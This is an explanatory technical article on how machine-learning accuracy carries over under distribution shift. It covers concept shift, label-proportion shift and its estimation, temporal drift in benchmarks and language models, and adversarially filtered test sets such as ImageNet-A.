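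Concept shift was also common in WhyShift outside the seven featured comparisons. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in $P(y \mid x)$ accounted for more than half of the loss. For accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota, however, changes in the inputs accounted for most of the loss in 13 of the 18 pairs with drops above 5 points. TableShift, another benchmark of tabular data, links losses mainly to changes in class proportions.

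### When concept shift reverses a perfect line

In-distribution and shifted accuracy can stay linked under concept shift. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, by Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, analyses ridge regression when the inputs keep their distribution but the true weights relating them to the outcome change from $\beta$ to $\beta'$. Let $\kappa$ be the length of $\beta'$ divided by the length of $\beta$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them.

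Take squared error, leave out the noise in the outcomes, and scale it so that a model with no training data has an ID error of 1. That model always predicts zero, so its shifted error is $\kappa^2$. A model with unlimited data learns $\beta$ exactly, so its ID error is 0 and its shifted error is $1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2$. Unlimited data is better than none after the shift only if

$$\kappa\cos\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

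Nguyen and colleagues call the shift weak above this threshold and strong below it. In the limit of many inputs and examples, if all inputs vary equally and the ridge penalty is the best one for ID data, their formulas reduce to an exact line:

$$\text{shifted error} = (2\kappa\cos\theta - 1)\times\text{ID error} + 1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2$$

Models trained on different amounts of data all lie on this line. Its slope is positive for weak shifts, zero at the threshold and negative for strong ones.

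For example, suppose all inputs start with weights of equal size, and the shift leaves a share $r$ of those weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Then $\kappa\cos\theta$ and $\kappa^2$ both equal $r$. If $r$ is 70%, going from no data to unlimited data lowers shifted error from 0.7 to 0.3. If $r$ is 30%, the same increase in data raises shifted error from 0.3 to 0.7, even though ID error falls from 1 to 0 in both cases.

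The relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can bend when some inputs vary more than others, because a model needs more data to learn the effects of inputs that vary little. If a strong shift affects only the inputs that vary little, shifted error falls and then rises as the model gets more data. If the shift affects only the inputs that vary most, shifted error rises and then falls.

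Nguyen and colleagues also trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers' errors closely matched the theory, so under a strong shift, giving them more examples made their predictions worse.

This result covers models that differ only in their amount of training data. WhyShift compares very different methods, which can disagree about the people affected by a shift, so the greater scatter in its plots is unsurprising.

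### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models also learn from examples in their input. They read a labelled table and predict outcomes for new rows without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, TabPFN v2, with XGBoost on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift, and its lead was larger under concept shift. However, the two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets may have affected the size of the lead.

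*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, including TabPFN v2 and later versions of it, on three TableShift tasks. Each model's score, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 after the shift. Models with higher ID scores tended to have higher shifted scores, but on a credit task where ID scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74, two models with middling ID scores did best after the shift. The study didn't separate concept shift from other changes, and with so few models it reports no R-squared.

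Accuracy losses between fairly similar places can be small. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN-3.5 averaged 79.8% accuracy within a state and 78.3% between states, using Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. An earlier TabPFN had almost the same loss, scoring 79.6% and 78.2%.

A few labelled examples from the new place can help, especially under strong concept shift. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested small networks trained on text embeddings across 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. On the health insurance task, further training on 32 labelled examples from the new state improved performance by an average of 1.2 points overall and 5.4 points in the 500 hardest shifts.

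## What happens when only the class proportions change?

When only the class proportions change, each model remains as accurate within each class as before. This makes the shift much easier to handle than one where unrecorded variables change the outcome, in which case nobody can calculate the effect on accuracy without new labels.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose 80% of the messages that reach a mail filter are genuine and 20% are spam. A wave of spam then reverses these proportions, but the messages of each kind look the same as before. A model's recall for a class is the share of that class it labels correctly. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the data and $r_k$ is the model's recall for it, then

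$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k \pi_k\, r_k$$

The recalls stay fixed in a pure label-proportion shift. If the new shares are $\pi'_k$, the change in accuracy is therefore

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\, r_k$$

With two classes, the change in accuracy equals the change in class 1's share multiplied by the difference between the two classes' recalls. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) points out that ID accuracy carries over unchanged only if the two recalls are equal, which is unlikely in practice.

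The table shows two models before and after the wave of spam.

| Model | Recall, genuine | Recall, spam | Accuracy at 80% genuine | Accuracy at 20% genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A is better before the shift and B is better after it. They are equally accurate when 60% of the messages are genuine.

The formula also implies that, under this kind of shift, a model's error rate can grow by at most the same factor as the share of the fastest-growing class. Spam became four times as common, so A's error rate could have risen from 10% to at most 40%, and it rose to 25%.

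### How decision thresholds affect the line

Models stay on a rising line if their recalls on the two classes rise together, as accuracy by day and by night had to in the earlier example with two regions. But A has higher recall on one class and B has higher recall on the other. A difference in decision threshold, the score above which a model labels a message genuine, can be enough to cause this.

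Suppose each model gives every message a score, and the scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Better models put the two class averages further apart. If the averages are $d$ apart and the threshold gives the highest accuracy at 80% genuine, the recalls are

$$r_{\text{genuine}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln 4}{d}\right), \qquad r_{\text{spam}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln 4}{d}\right)$$

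The table shows three models with this threshold, followed by two versions of the middle one with other thresholds.

| Distance $d$ | Best threshold for | Recall, genuine | Recall, spam | Accuracy at 80% genuine | Accuracy at 20% genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% genuine | 97% | 19% | 81% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% genuine | 95% | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% genuine | 98% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% genuine | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
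| 2 | 20% genuine | 62% | 95% | 69% | 89% |

Among the first three models, shifted accuracy rises with ID accuracy, although the trend is curved even on the probit scale. Among the three versions with $d = 2$, shifted accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. These versions separate the classes equally well, so the decline is due entirely to their different thresholds.

Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recalls, does not change in a pure label-proportion shift, so on a plot of balanced accuracies every model lies on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. A has a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and B has 85%. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which model to use for a particular mix of messages. B had the higher balanced accuracy even before the wave of spam, when A made fewer mistakes.

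If the new proportions are known, a developer can move the threshold without retraining the model. This works best if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the messages given a 90% probability of being genuine really are genuine. The corrected probabilities are

$$P'(y = k \mid x) = \frac{w_k\, P(y = k \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, P(y = j \mid x)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}$$

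In the mail example, the odds that a message is genuine fall by a factor of 16. The filter should now accept a message only if its original probability of being genuine was above 94%. For the model with $d = 2$, this correction raises shifted accuracy from 69% to 89%.

### Estimating the new proportions without labels

Counting a model's answers is a poor way to estimate the new proportions. After the wave of spam, model A labels 43% of messages as genuine, although only 20% are. González and colleagues explain that a model's bias towards one kind of mistake also biases these counts.

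Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct the count using the model's known error rates. Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs only the model's answers, labelled data from the original source and unlabelled data from the new one. A labels 95% of genuine messages and 30% of spam as genuine. If $q$ is the new share of genuine messages, then

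$$0.43 = 0.95\,q + 0.30\,(1 - q)$$

The solution is $q = 0.20$, so A's new accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 75\%$. The same estimate of $q$ gives the accuracy of B, or of any other model whose recalls are known. In a pure label-proportion shift, developers can therefore predict each model's accuracy even when the models' in-distribution and shifted accuracies do not fall on a line.

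With more classes, there is one equation for each possible answer $i$:

$$P'(\hat{y} = i) = \sum_j P(\hat{y} = i \mid y = j)\; P'(y = j)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $P'$ refers to the new data. The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The inputs within each class keep their distribution.
2. Every class in the new data also appears in the original data.
3. The equations have a single solution, which fails if the model cannot tell some classes apart.

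The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a better model gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 new messages, the 43% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.65, the difference between 0.95 and 0.30, gives an error of 2.4 points in $q$, which changes A's predicted accuracy by only 0.6 points. If the difference were 0.10, the error in $q$ would be about 16 points.

Epidemiologists used a similar estimator in 1966 to compare medical tests, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Moreo equates the method with "adjusted classify and count", which Forman proposed in 2008. Moreo also proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would solve the other two: estimating class proportions, calibrating a model for new data and predicting its accuracy on that data.

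Another long-standing method corrects each example's class probabilities using the current estimate of the class proportions, updates the estimate from the corrected probabilities, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, instead update the proportions after each example. They report better results than the leading maximum-likelihood methods on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but their method also assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

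Volpi and colleagues train many candidate models, predict how accurate each will be on a new batch of unlabelled data, and use the one with the highest predicted accuracy for that batch. In the mail example, this would select A before the wave of spam and B after it. They tested the method on 25 datasets, using 1,000 batches of 100 examples per dataset, with random class proportions. They report much higher accuracy than with the usual method of choosing one model by its accuracy on the original source. They changed only the class proportions, so the batches satisfied the method's main assumption by design.

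### When the inputs within a class also change

Suppose spammers change their wording, so model A catches 50% of spam instead of 70%. The table shows the estimates black-box shift estimation would give if it still used the old recalls.

| What changes | True share genuine | Share A labels genuine | Estimated share genuine | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 82% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
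| Class proportions | 20% | 43% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Wording of spam | 80% | 86% | 86% | 92% | 86% |
| Both | 20% | 59% | 45% | 81% | 59% |

When only the wording changes, the method counts the missed spam as extra genuine mail and predicts that accuracy will rise, but it falls. Correcting the threshold for the estimated share of spam would then let even more spam through. When both the wording and the class proportions change, the predicted accuracy is 22 points too high.

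The share of messages labelled genuine would reveal this only if it fell below 30% or above 95%, because any share in between fits some value of $q$. Lipton and colleagues suggest a stronger check, reweighting the original examples to match the estimated class proportions and comparing their inputs with those of the new messages. A difference larger than sampling error would show that the assumptions are wrong.

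González and colleagues tested six ways of estimating class proportions under several kinds of shift. Many methods that worked for a change in class proportions alone failed under other kinds of shift, and none worked under all of them. Several kinds of shift occurred together during the Covid-19 epidemic, when the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

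### Corrections under mixed shifts

The Covid-19 example comes from Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, which tests corrections when class proportions and the inputs within each class change together. They call this relaxed label shift and define it by a limit on how much each class may change:

$$\max_y D\big(P(x \mid y),\, P'(x \mid y)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$D$ is a distance between distributions and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The class proportions can change by any amount.

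Garg and colleagues took 14 datasets of images, text and tables in which the source of the data changes, for example to a new hospital or a new style of picture. They resampled the shifted data to change the class proportions by varying amounts. This gave 560 pairs of source and shifted data, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

The experiments mainly tested domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled data from the original source and unlabelled data from the new one. When class proportions changed little or not at all, these methods often beat ordinary training on the labelled data alone. Under the most severe changes, nearly all of them did worse. Some of these methods train the network to represent the two datasets similarly. If one dataset is mostly genuine mail and the other mostly spam, this can push the representations of spam towards those of genuine messages.

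Two simple corrections helped. The first balances the classes during training, using the model's predictions as labels for the new data. The second estimates the new class proportions and adjusts the model's probabilities to match, which amounts to moving its thresholds. Together they often added 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed results by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. On text data, ordinary training with only the second correction did best overall.

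Corrections for class proportions can therefore help even when their main assumption is false. But in the image tests, the second correction slightly lowered the accuracy of some methods when the proportions had changed little or not at all. Lipton and colleagues had recommended correcting a model only after detecting a shift. Garg and colleagues also found that their results still fell short of the best possible ones, and they could not say in general which changes within classes would leave the estimates reliable.

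*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses the same definition of relaxed label shift. It suggests that the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 may differ too much to meet that definition with a small $\epsilon$, and instead simulates milder changes by altering test images. Yet models' accuracies on the two datasets fall very close to a line. If the suggestion is right, a change within classes can violate the assumption behind these corrections even when the accuracies still follow a line.

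### How much class proportions explain in TableShift

In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues tested 19 types of model on 15 prediction tasks with real tabular data, using the version of each model with the best ID validation accuracy. Across all tasks and models, ID and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. They then added the squared change in the share of positive labels as a second predictor of shifted accuracy, and report an R-squared of 0.993 in one part of the paper and 0.996 in another.

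These values greatly overstate the fit. For CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, the published accuracies and class proportions give an ordinary R-squared of 0.60 for ID accuracy alone and 0.74 with class proportions added. The result is 0.99 only if R-squared measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which is probably how Gardner and colleagues calculated their values. On that measure, predicting the same shifted accuracy for every task would score 0.97. Class proportions still improve the prediction, but by much less than 0.99 suggests.

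The improvement also does not show that class proportions caused the losses. The largest loss came on the task of predicting whether pupils will answer their next question correctly, where the shifted data came from pupils at new schools. The share of wrong answers rose from 30.5% to 56.3%, a factor of 1.85. CatBoost's error rate was 5.7% on the ID data, so a change in class proportions alone could have raised it to 10.5% at most. It rose to 41.6%, so most of the loss had another cause.

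On some other tasks, the change in class proportions explains the entire drop in accuracy, because the models had learned almost nothing beyond which class was more common. Every model tested for predicting high levels of lead in children's blood scored 97.1% on the ID data and about 92.0% on the shifted data, the same accuracies as always answering "no".

A similar problem affected a task about repaying home loans. Eight of the twelve models were only as accurate as always predicting the outcome that was more common before the shift. Their accuracy fell from 74.5% to 43.1% when that outcome became less common. CatBoost's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 58.2%, so it was 1.8 points behind those eight models before the shift and 15 points ahead after it. However, the ID test set had only 278 loans, so the 1.8-point gap amounts to five loans.

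### Why TableShift and WhyShift seem to disagree

TableShift shows a clear overall trend, whereas WhyShift found weak trends in most of its featured comparisons. The two benchmarks measure different things. TableShift pools tuned models across tasks of very different difficulty. CatBoost's ID accuracy, for example, ranges from 65.9% for hospital readmissions to 98.8% for sepsis. The pooled correlation therefore mainly shows that tasks with high ID accuracy tend to have high shifted accuracy too.

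Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of source and shifted data in WhyShift. Differences in difficulty between tasks cannot create a trend within one pair, so the results are more relevant to choosing a model for a particular task, although badly tuned configurations can distort the fit.

In TableShift's own income task, the correlation between ID and shifted accuracy depends heavily on which models are included. Across all 19 types of model, R-squared is 0.95, largely because two methods did badly on both the ID and the shifted data. Those two are among seven that need training data from several groups, such as different regions. Among the other twelve, R-squared is only 0.19. Their ID accuracies differ by at most 1.4 points, which would hide some of any trend, but ID accuracy would still give a developer little help in choosing among them.

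## Does accuracy on past data predict accuracy on future data?

Every model in use works on data from after its training period. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu cases from web searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number of cases in 2013. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on past data, so it can't reveal such a failure in advance, but it may still show which model will do best later.

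### How time mixes the kinds of shift

Several parts of a dataset often change at once over time, and Cai and Ye (2025) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* that this also happens within the training data.

The Wild-Time datasets contain several of these changes. Hairstyles and clothing in American school yearbooks change over the decades, which gives a model new inputs. The class proportions change in every dataset. The same words in a paper's title also came to suggest a different subject, because attacks on neural networks were once mainly a topic for computer security researchers but later became more common in machine learning.

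New facts matter most for language models. The answer to "Who leads New Zealand?" can change while the question stays the same. This is a concept shift, because the answer depends on the date and the question doesn't state it. Adding the date determines which answer is right, but a model may still not know that answer if the change came after its training.

### How a temporal test works

In a temporal test, researchers choose a cut-off date and train on most of the examples from before it. They measure ID accuracy on a random sample of the remaining earlier examples, and shifted accuracy on examples from after the cut-off. A random split instead puts examples from all dates in both the training and test sets, so it measures accuracy only on periods the training data cover.

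Shuffling can also leak information. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and two similar flats in one building sell in the same month. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can predict the second price closely from the first. It has no sale from the same month to learn from when it predicts next year's prices.

A lower score on later data doesn't prove that drift caused the drop, because the later examples may be harder. To check, researchers can train a second model on data that include the later period and test both models on the same later examples.

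### Drops and rankings in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods on image tasks and 11 on the other tasks, using the same network for every method within a task. The table shows scores for ordinary training, except for the last column, which shows the rank correlation between ID and future scores across the methods, based on the published averages.

| Task | Years covered | ID score | Future score | Future score after training on all years | Rank correlation |
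|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 | 0.28 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 0.75 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 | −0.14 |
| Topic of news headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 0.67 |
| Subject of preprints, from titles | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 0.28 |

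The scores are accuracies, except for death in hospital, which is scored by the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%. The drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the ID scores. Neither figure estimates typical drift, because Yao and colleagues chose each cut-off to give the largest drop and left out datasets without a substantial, gradual drop. On a rainfall dataset they left out, training on all months instead of only the earlier ones raised accuracy by just 1.5 points.

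Training on data from all years recovered most of the drop in score on future data for five tasks, so harder examples in later years don't explain those drops. For hospital readmission, training on all years lowered the score on future data further, so a lack of recent training data can't explain that drop.

The size of the drop does not determine whether the methods keep their ranking. Ordinary training lost 9.0 points on news headlines and 7.8 on preprint titles, but the rank correlations were 0.67 and 0.28. The low correlations for portraits and hospital deaths are less reliable because the methods' ID scores were within about 3 points of one another. Ordinary training's future scores on these two tasks also had standard deviations of 6 to 9 points across three training runs.

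### Why satellite images keep the line

On satellite images, the five most accurate methods ranked in the same order on past and future data. The other eight, with in-distribution accuracies between 46.6% and 47.7%, show no clear trend. A line through all 13 methods has an R-squared of 0.985, almost the same as Miller and colleagues found for models trained on images up to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards.

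On preprint titles, ordinary training had the highest in-distribution accuracy but ranked sixth on future titles. The four methods that did best on future titles train on the years in order, so they finish with the most recent data. Their accuracy fell by only about 1 point after the cut-off. On satellite images, the same four methods were about 10 points less accurate than ordinary training both before and after the cut-off.

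The kind of drift probably explains this difference. A park keeps its label when the haze or the surrounding buildings change, so drift in satellite images is mostly a change in the inputs, and better recognition helps in every year. Words in preprint titles can come to indicate different subjects, which favours a model that gives more weight to recent years. Input changes also dominated the census comparison between 2010 and 2017, which kept a fairly clear trend. But this explanation is an inference, because Yao and colleagues did not separate changes in inputs from changes in meaning.

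### Ten years of photographs

In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 into 11 consecutive periods and labelled 3,300 from each of the last ten. The classes include things that change quickly in appearance, such as computers, cameras and cosplay. A classifier trained on the first labelled period was 90% accurate on photographs from that period and 82% on those from the last.

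They also compared methods for updating a model from one period to the next. Nine versions that trained a whole network scored 66.0% to 77.8% on the current period and lost 1.7 to 2.8 points on the next one. Computed from their published averages, the rank correlation between current and next-period accuracy is 0.99, and between current accuracy and average accuracy over all later periods it is 0.98. Among nine versions that trained only a final layer on pretrained features, the correlation between current and next-period accuracy was 0.82. Six of these scored within 0.3 points of one another on the current period, so small differences could easily change their order.

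### Industrial tables

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 datasets from existing tabular benchmarks. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-based split. They therefore built a benchmark from eight industrial tables, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times.

Rubachev and colleagues compared four methods on random and time-based splits of the same sizes. XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on the time-based test in six of the eight datasets. With random splits, TabR, which bases its predictions on similar training rows, beat a plain neural network on two datasets and XGBoost on a third. But on the full time-based benchmark, TabR had an average rank of 6.0, behind the plain network's 5.0 and XGBoost's 2.9. They suggest that old rows become less useful for predicting new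 ones, and that XGBoost may benefit from leaks in random splits.

Part of the change in ranking came from the training procedure, which set aside the most recent past data for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop), so the models did not train on these data. Cai and Ye instead drew the validation examples at random from the past and left the future test set unchanged. Performance improved, especially for methods like TabR, and the ranking moved closer to the usual one on random-split benchmarks, although results became less stable. A random split of past data can therefore be useful for validation even though it is a misleading test of future accuracy.

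Differences in dataset size can also be mistaken for an effect of time. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark with both random-split and temporal tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the TabPFN-3.5 foundation model came first overall, but that tuned ensembles of simple neural networks did better on temporal tables, which tend to be larger. On temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods.

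### Language models after their training cut-off

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other text from those two years and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words a higher probability. The first model's perplexity was 6% higher than the second's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened with each month after the cut-off.

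The older model's performance declined fastest on names and numbers. Its perplexity was 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. Context helped a great deal, lowering perplexity from 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article to 76 the second time, if the first appearance was still within the text the model could use.

The decline can be much steeper on questions about recent facts. In *TiEBe* (2025), accuracy was fairly stable for world events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, around when the models' training data ended. *NeoQA* (2025) used 2,208 questions from weekly news quizzes between June 2022 and September 2024, and every model's accuracy tended to fall over that period.

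*FinCutBench* (2026) controls better for question difficulty. It has 200 financial questions for each of 45 months. Between the first four and last four months of each model's test window, accuracy fell by 46.8 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 50.2 for GPT-6-Astra. Older Qwen2.5 models, released before those windows began, lost only 3.3 and 3.9 points on the same questions. Harder questions therefore probably explain little of the decline, although the older models may have lost less because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

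The decline also depends on what a question requires. In *Test of Time* (2025), which used questions made from preprints, accuracy generally fell after the cut-off on fill-in-the-blank questions but not on multi-step questions written by a language model. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cut-off than on the full set, but the largest drop was 3.99%. Memorised answers to older questions can also contribute to such drops.

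### Whether better models decay more slowly

A better model can lose fewer percentage points just because its accuracy starts higher, so losses are easier to compare in probit units. On CLEAR, models with pretrained features lost an average of 0.9 points between neighbouring periods, compared with 2.1 for the others. But in probit units the losses are about 0.05 and 0.06, so pretraining mainly raised the starting accuracy. Lazaridou and colleagues likewise found that larger language models showed the same decline over time, and that a model trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger that wasn't.

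Some models with high ID accuracy lose more accuracy on future data. In *Drift Happens* (2026), convolutional networks had the highest ID accuracy on yearbook portraits but lost the most on future years, about 14 points. The paper suggests this is because the features that best separate the classes are also the most specific to the training years. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes a method that had higher ID accuracy on satellite images but kept its relative performance less well over time. Even so, the model that loses the most accuracy can still outperform others on future data. For example, a model that falls from 93% to 79% is still more accurate than one that falls from 80% to 75%.

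Recent language models show no simple pattern either. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on puzzles posted by 2020 and on the newest ones. The best model on the older puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the worst, Haiku 4.5, each lost 10 points on the newest. The other seven lost between 6 and 24 points, but the models ranked in a similar order on both sets (rank correlation 0.92). Grok 4.7 lost the most even though the newest puzzles predate its stated training cut-off, so a lack of recent training data can't explain its loss.

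### Forecasting the next period's accuracy

Developers can use past drift to forecast future accuracy. They can backtest a forecasting method by making a forecast from only the scores available at an earlier date, then comparing it with later scores. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) did this for 19 versions of open language models on dated tasks, 12 for yearly forecasts and 10 for monthly ones. The table shows the average errors of three forecasts, including one by Chronos-2, a model for predicting time series.

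| Forecast based on | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest score only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Better forecasts of accuracy do not always give better rankings. If $e_m$ is the forecast error for model $m$ and $\bar{e}$ is the average error over all models, then

$$e_m = \bar{e} + (e_m - \bar{e})$$

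Only the part in brackets can change the predicted order. For monthly forecasts, using the latest score instead of the historical average reduced the total error by 19.8%, but reduced the bracketed part by only 3.3%. Using the latest score also identified the best model less often.

The ranking of models can still change in ways that old scores don't show. On preprint titles, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on was the best model in ten of them. For yearly forecasts, methods that took time into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than 2 points worse than the best available one.

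Drift does not always lower accuracy or proceed at a steady pace. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models were worse at matching citations for later scientific papers but better at answering questions about later news. *Time Matters* (2024) found that performance losses tracked changes in biomedical texts more closely than they tracked elapsed time.

### Why abrupt events defeat backtesting

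Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% in four successive years. For the next year, the historical average gives a forecast of 87%, the latest score gives 84%, and a linear trend gives 82%. The trend forecast is right if accuracy keeps drifting down at the same rate, but even that forecast is 17 points too high if a pandemic cuts accuracy to 65%. Extending that 19-point drop would then give a forecast of 46% for the following year, although accuracy might have stopped falling.

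A longer record of past data doesn't make future accuracy predictable if it contains no event comparable to the one that causes the shift. Lazaridou and colleagues note that the word "COVID-19" had zero probability before late 2019, so nobody could have predicted from earlier text that it would become common. The epidemic also combined several kinds of shift, so past drift was a poor guide to both their size and their mix. A model can have good average accuracy in backtesting and still do very badly in one year.

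Wild-Time's selection rules exclude datasets where performance drops suddenly, so it leaves out some of the shifts that are hardest to forecast. Yao and colleagues left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance dropped suddenly in 2017. For a model trained on data up to 2016, predictions for the next four years had a correlation of 0.36 with the measured values, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on all years.

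## Why do test sets filtered against one model bend the trend?

Adversarial filtering builds the shift around the mistakes of one reference model, whereas drift over time changes the data in the same way for every model. On an adversarially filtered test set, accuracy tends to stay near zero for weak models and climb steeply once models become more accurate than the reference model.

### How ImageNet-A selects its pictures

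In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set meant to exclude pictures that classifiers can get right from simple spurious cues alone. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another and downloaded pictures that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. They kept a picture only if two reference ResNet-50 networks both got all ten crops of it wrong and neither gave the right class a probability above 15%.

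For dragonflies, this filter cut 81,413 candidates to 8,925. Limiting how often the same confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452, from which people chose 80 clear pictures by hand. The full ImageNet-A set has 7,500 pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of these classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 that played no part in the filtering scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A.

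### Deriving the bend

Suppose the reference model is right on a share $r$ of the candidate pool and another model is right on a share $a$. The filtered set contains the remaining share, $1 - r$, so the other model's accuracy on it is

$$\text{filtered accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{other model right, reference model wrong})}{1 - r}$$

Errors are nested if a better model solves everything that a worse one solves. A model weaker than the reference then solves nothing in the filtered set, and a stronger one solves a share $a - r$ of the pool that the reference model missed. This gives

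$$\text{filtered accuracy} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a - r}{1 - r}\right)$$

With $r = 0.76$, a model that is right on 80% of the pool scores $0.04/0.24$, or 17%, on the filtered set, and each further point on the pool adds about 4.2 points there. If the models' errors are independent, however, the other model still scores $a$ on the filtered set, so the trend does not bend.

The table shows both cases and a mixture, in which errors are nested on 90% of the pool and independent on the rest.

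| Accuracy on the pool | Nested errors | Mixture | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 6% | 60% |
| 70% | 0% | 7% | 70% |
| 76% (same as the reference) | 0% | 8% | 76% |
| 80% | 17% | 23% | 80% |
| 88% | 50% | 54% | 88% |

Real models lie between the extremes. For most of the ImageNet pairs that Mania and Sra compared, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 5% of pictures. If the reference model has 76% accuracy, a share of 5% gives a weaker model 21% accuracy on the filtered set, which is above zero but far below what independent errors would give.

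Filtering also violates the conditions under which theory predicts a linear trend. The shift is no longer independent of the models, and the test set contains no examples that the reference model gets right.

### The measured curve

Taori and colleagues found such a bend, or "knee", in ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

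A slope of 8 implies a reference accuracy of 87.5% under the nested-error formula. That is higher than ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76% on all thousand ImageNet classes, but Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet test pictures from only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, and ordinary classifiers do much better on those pictures. The agreement is rough because the formula uses accuracy on the candidate pool instead.

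A steep slope makes small improvements look large. If $r$ is 0.90 and errors are nested, a model that improves from 91% to 93% on the pool triples its filtered score, from 10% to 30%.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that changing a model's architecture raised accuracy on ImageNet-A more than adding data or altering the training images did. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised its accuracy to 11.4%, while the transformer DeiT-base reached 28.2%. But a filter built on ResNet-50 favours networks that make different mistakes from ResNet-50, which may explain part of DeiT-base's lead.

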